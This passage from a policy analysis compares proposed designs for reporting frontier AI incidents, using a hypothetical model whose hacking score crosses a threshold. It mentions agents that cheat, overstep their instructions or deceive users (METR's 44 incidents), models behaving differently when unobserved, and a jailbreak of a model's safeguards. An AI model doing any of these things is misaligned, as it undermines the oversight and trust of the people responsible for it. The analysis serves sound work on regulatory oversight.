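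They admit that their own framework has this fault. If a released model has become better at hacking but nobody has yet misused it, no event has occurred, so an assessor might have nothing to put through the first gate. A government could fix this at the third gate, which already requires no evidence of harm for a short list of dangers, following the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. It could add to that list any released model that has crossed a threshold for catastrophic ability.

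That item's place on the list is debatable. Gomez and colleagues reserve the list for cases in which there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A crossed threshold clearly meets the last condition, but a developer with good filters could deny that it meets the second.

### Reports on internal use, with a confidential annex

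*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what a company should tell regulators about the models it uses internally. California, New York and the EU all address the risk from internal use but give little detail on what a report should contain, and the guide is meant to satisfy all three.

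The proposal covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the company would have to give evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Means includes the model's scores on hacking tests, motive includes how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved, and opportunity includes how closely the company monitors it. Delaney and colleagues warn that claims of low risk based on a lack of means are the most likely to stop being true, because models keep getting more capable.

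The company would put the evidence about employees in a confidential annex for regulators, including how it vets staff, how it logs their use of models, how many people it has flagged as possible risks, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. A spy inside the company could use these details to avoid detection. The evidence about misbehaving models is more suitable for a public summary, although Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving model might read it. This secrecy is narrower than California's blanket exemption for internal-use summaries because it covers only information that would help an attacker.

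A company applies three tests to decide when to file. First, it checks whether the system is riskier than anything the company has released, for instance because the model is newer or has fewer filters. If so, it checks whether its last safety case still holds. If the safety case has failed, the company must send a new one within 14 days, either in full or covering only the part that changed. Third, it files a routine report if three months have passed since the last report.

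The first test excludes models already on sale, and it could reduce what the regulator hears when public risk rises. Suppose a company's public model scores 22% on a hacking test and an internal model scores 40%, which puts the internal model in scope. If customers then find a way to make the public model score 58%, the internal one may drop out of scope because it is no longer the riskier of the two.

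A regulator could adopt the second and third tests and drop the first, because a failed safety case would work equally well as a trigger for models on sale. Delaney and colleagues could fairly reply that an employee gains little from a model weaker than one anybody can buy, and that they wrote the guide for models that outsiders cannot examine. But customers cannot see a public model's internal threshold or the reasoning behind its safeguards either.

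### Leaving near misses to voluntary channels

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that the law may require companies to report precisely defined incidents. It argues that near misses, anomalies and other early signs are "generally better suited" to voluntary sharing. It says broad duties would overwhelm officials with reports, and companies would share less with one another if a confidential exchange could trigger a legal obligation. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company already knows the cause.

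The worry about volume is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

The Forum already runs a voluntary channel under an information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples or figures.

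In a voluntary channel, a company can choose not to report bad news. For example, Amazon discovered a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and the agreement covers jailbreaks, but the government learned of the discovery only by chance. Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's success with voluntary reports would carry over to AI. Labour unions help run some of the aviation schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Competition between AI developers discourages them from sharing. Compulsory reporting seems to change how companies behave. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in states that made companies report breaches to the attorney general.

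Voluntary and compulsory channels can coexist, however, and Wei and Heim found that most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary. The Forum's argument against compulsory reporting also applies less to crossed thresholds than to near misses in general. The Forum says a compulsory trigger should be specific enough for companies to apply consistently and should refer to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. A score of 58% on a test with a limit of 50% meets that standard better than most injuries would, because companies can report it without settling what caused it.

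### One invented model under the four designs

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on 1 March. The model completes 22 of the 100 tasks in the company's hacking test, below the company's internal risk threshold of 50. On 1 July an outside programmer publishes new agent software. The developer tests the model with it, and at noon on 12 July the model completes 58 tasks. The model itself is unchanged, and no one has been harmed. California would require no incident report, and the EU's Code would require an updated model report with no fixed date. The table shows what the four designs would add.

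| | Ortega | Gomez and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer | Nobody has a stated duty | The developer, if it also uses a riskier version itself | The developer, if it chooses |
| Deadline | Noon on 13 July | None given | 26 July | None |
| Detail | What happened, its effects and the response so far | Enough to apply the eight gates | A revised safety case with test methods and counterarguments | Whatever members find useful |
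| Who sees it | One government agency | Other governments, after an alert | The regulator, with a redacted summary for the public | The other members |
| What must follow | Nothing, but the agency may investigate and order changes | Shared information, after an alert | Nothing | Nothing |

Under Ortega's design, whether the developer must report depends largely on what it wrote before March. If it claimed that the model would stay below 50, the new result is clearly reportable, and the developer could not delay by pointing out that scores vary. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would still complete 58 or more tasks about 7% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. One run therefore does not prove that the model is over the threshold, but it does weaken the claim that the model is under it, which is enough to require a report. If the developer had claimed only that its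 filters would stop hackers whatever the model could do, it could argue that a score of 58 does not weaken that claim.

After a short first notice, the agency would soon want more detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from 23 experts to work out what a report about an AI agent should record. It focuses on agents that attackers have compromised, but suggests that the same description could serve when the AI itself caused the trouble. The description covers the agent's tools and their versions, its permissions, its memory, its degree of independence and its logs. For the invented model, the name and version of the new software and the computing budget for each task would be essential, because without them officials could run the test themselves and get 22 again. Some of the experts also warned that attackers might target the reporting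 system, which is a reason to send this detail in stages.

Under the framework from Gomez and colleagues, somebody would first have to decide that a test result counts as an incident. The result would have no effect at the third gate, because the model has not helped anyone build a weapon and the developer still controls it. The fifth gate rates harm, and none has occurred. The eighth covers closely averted incidents, and nothing has been averted. An assessor could argue for an alert on the grounds that the same software probably improves rival models in other countries too. Otherwise the case would be discarded.

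Under the guide from Delaney and colleagues, the developer would not have to report anything about the version its customers use. But if its own security team runs the model with the filters off, that version would be in scope because it is riskier than the public one. The model's new hacking ability has undermined the old safety case, so the company would have to send a revision by 26 July. It could defend either publishing the score or keeping it confidential, because the guide lists hacking ability both as evidence about misbehaving models and as an indicator for insider threats.

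Under the Forum's approach, the developer could tell the other members that its model had gained a capability of concern. This might help quickly, since they could test their own models with the new software. The government would find out only if the developer offered a briefing.

No design in the table requires anyone to reduce the risk. Ortega's agency would have the power to act, but the bank examiners who received JPMorgan's breach reports had that power too. The designs could borrow banking's graded penalties, for example with a rule that a score above 50 restricts the model's hacking features to vetted customers until the developer shows that its filters work.

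### The incentive not to test

The invented developer learned of the problem because it chose to try the new agent software. If it had not, its latest score would still be 22, and it would have had nothing to report under any of the four designs. This gives developers a reason not to test, an incentive Arnold and Llerena also saw in California's internal-use summaries. Companies may also test in ways that are unlikely to find trouble. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

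A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that a test costs $c$, that it has a probability $p$ of revealing a crossed threshold, and that reporting the crossing costs the company $R$ in restrictions and lost sales. Suppose also that a regulator has a probability $q$ of catching a company that skips a compulsory test and fines it $F$. A company that cared only about these sums would test if

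$$c + pR < qF$$

If the test costs $100,000, the chance that the model has crossed a threshold is 10% and a report would cost $30 million, the left side comes to $3.1 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not outweigh that even if the company were certain to be caught. A fine of $600 million, which the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would outweigh it if the chance of being caught were more than about 0.5%. Where the law does not require the test, $F$ is zero and the company never gains by testing.

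These figures are invented, and real companies have other reasons to test, including lawsuits, customers and their own concern about the danger. But the formula shows that a harsher response to reports, which raises $R$, makes companies less willing to test. A regulator that can only respond by withdrawing the model will probably receive fewer reports than one that can begin with a small restriction.

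### Minimum testing and periodic filing

The most direct remedy is to require developers to test models after release. The interval between tests would usually matter more than the deadline for reporting the result. If the risk is equally likely to rise at any time between two tests, the rise goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, and the reporting deadline starts only after that.

| Interval between tests | Average time from change to report, 24-hour deadline | Average time from change to report, 14-day deadline |
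|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16 days | 29 days |
| 3 months | 47 days | 60 days |
| 6 months | 92 days | 105 days |
| 12 months | 184 days | 197 days |

A company that tests every month and reports within 14 days would inform the regulator much sooner than one that tests twice a year and reports within a day. The rule could require a new test whenever outside agent software beats the company's own by a set margin on a public benchmark, so that the company couldn't just rerun its March test with its March software. A test required this way would have detected the invented model's increased risk in July.

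To encourage testing, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer might be exempt from compulsory reporting if it tests enough before release and publishes a summary. This could make the problem worse if a legislature copied it carelessly. The hypothetical developer tested properly before release, so it would have earned the exemption in March and owed no report in July. To prevent this, the exemption would have to lapse unless the developer kept testing.

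Periodic filing lets a regulator see when a test is missing. The quarterly report that Delaney and colleagues recommend would be due whether or not anything had happened, and a company that left out a standard kind of evidence would have to explain why. If the invented developer filed every three months from its release, its September report would have to include a new hacking score or a reason for not having one. The regulator could question a weak reason, whereas without a required report it would have nothing to question. Arnold and Llerena add that regular reports give companies less reason to rush their assessments before a launch. But a quarterly report can arrive three months after a risk has risen, so it works better as a backstop than as a warning.

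Legal duties do not guarantee reports, either. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines.

### Outside testers and protected staff

An outside tester does not lose sales when a model's risk score goes up. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes a 2026 assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored those models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. Companies are evidently willing to give outside testers access, at least when they can choose the tester.

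*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that assessors work inside a developer for a time. It suggests that the resulting evidence could also support the internal-use reports that California requires, which would offset some of the cost. To reassure companies, it mentions exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish anything. Such a clause would let the invented developer withdraw on the day it saw the 58. A regulator could allow withdrawal to prevent publication but still require the assessors to report any crossed threshold to it. American audit law stops senior auditors from taking senior financial jobs at a client for a year, and a similar rule for assessors would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

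Staff who can safely contact a regulator may know things that test results don't reveal. If managers at the invented developer had decided in July not to try the new software because they feared the score, an engineer could have reported the decision. A regulator also learns more when it receives reports from several kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA through one main system and at least ten others.

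But they also found that people fear being identified even when a system is anonymous. Only a handful of employees may run a company's hacking tests, so managers could often guess who had sent a report. Removing names from reports, as NASA does for pilots, would protect such an employee much less than a ban on retaliation that the regulator was willing to enforce.
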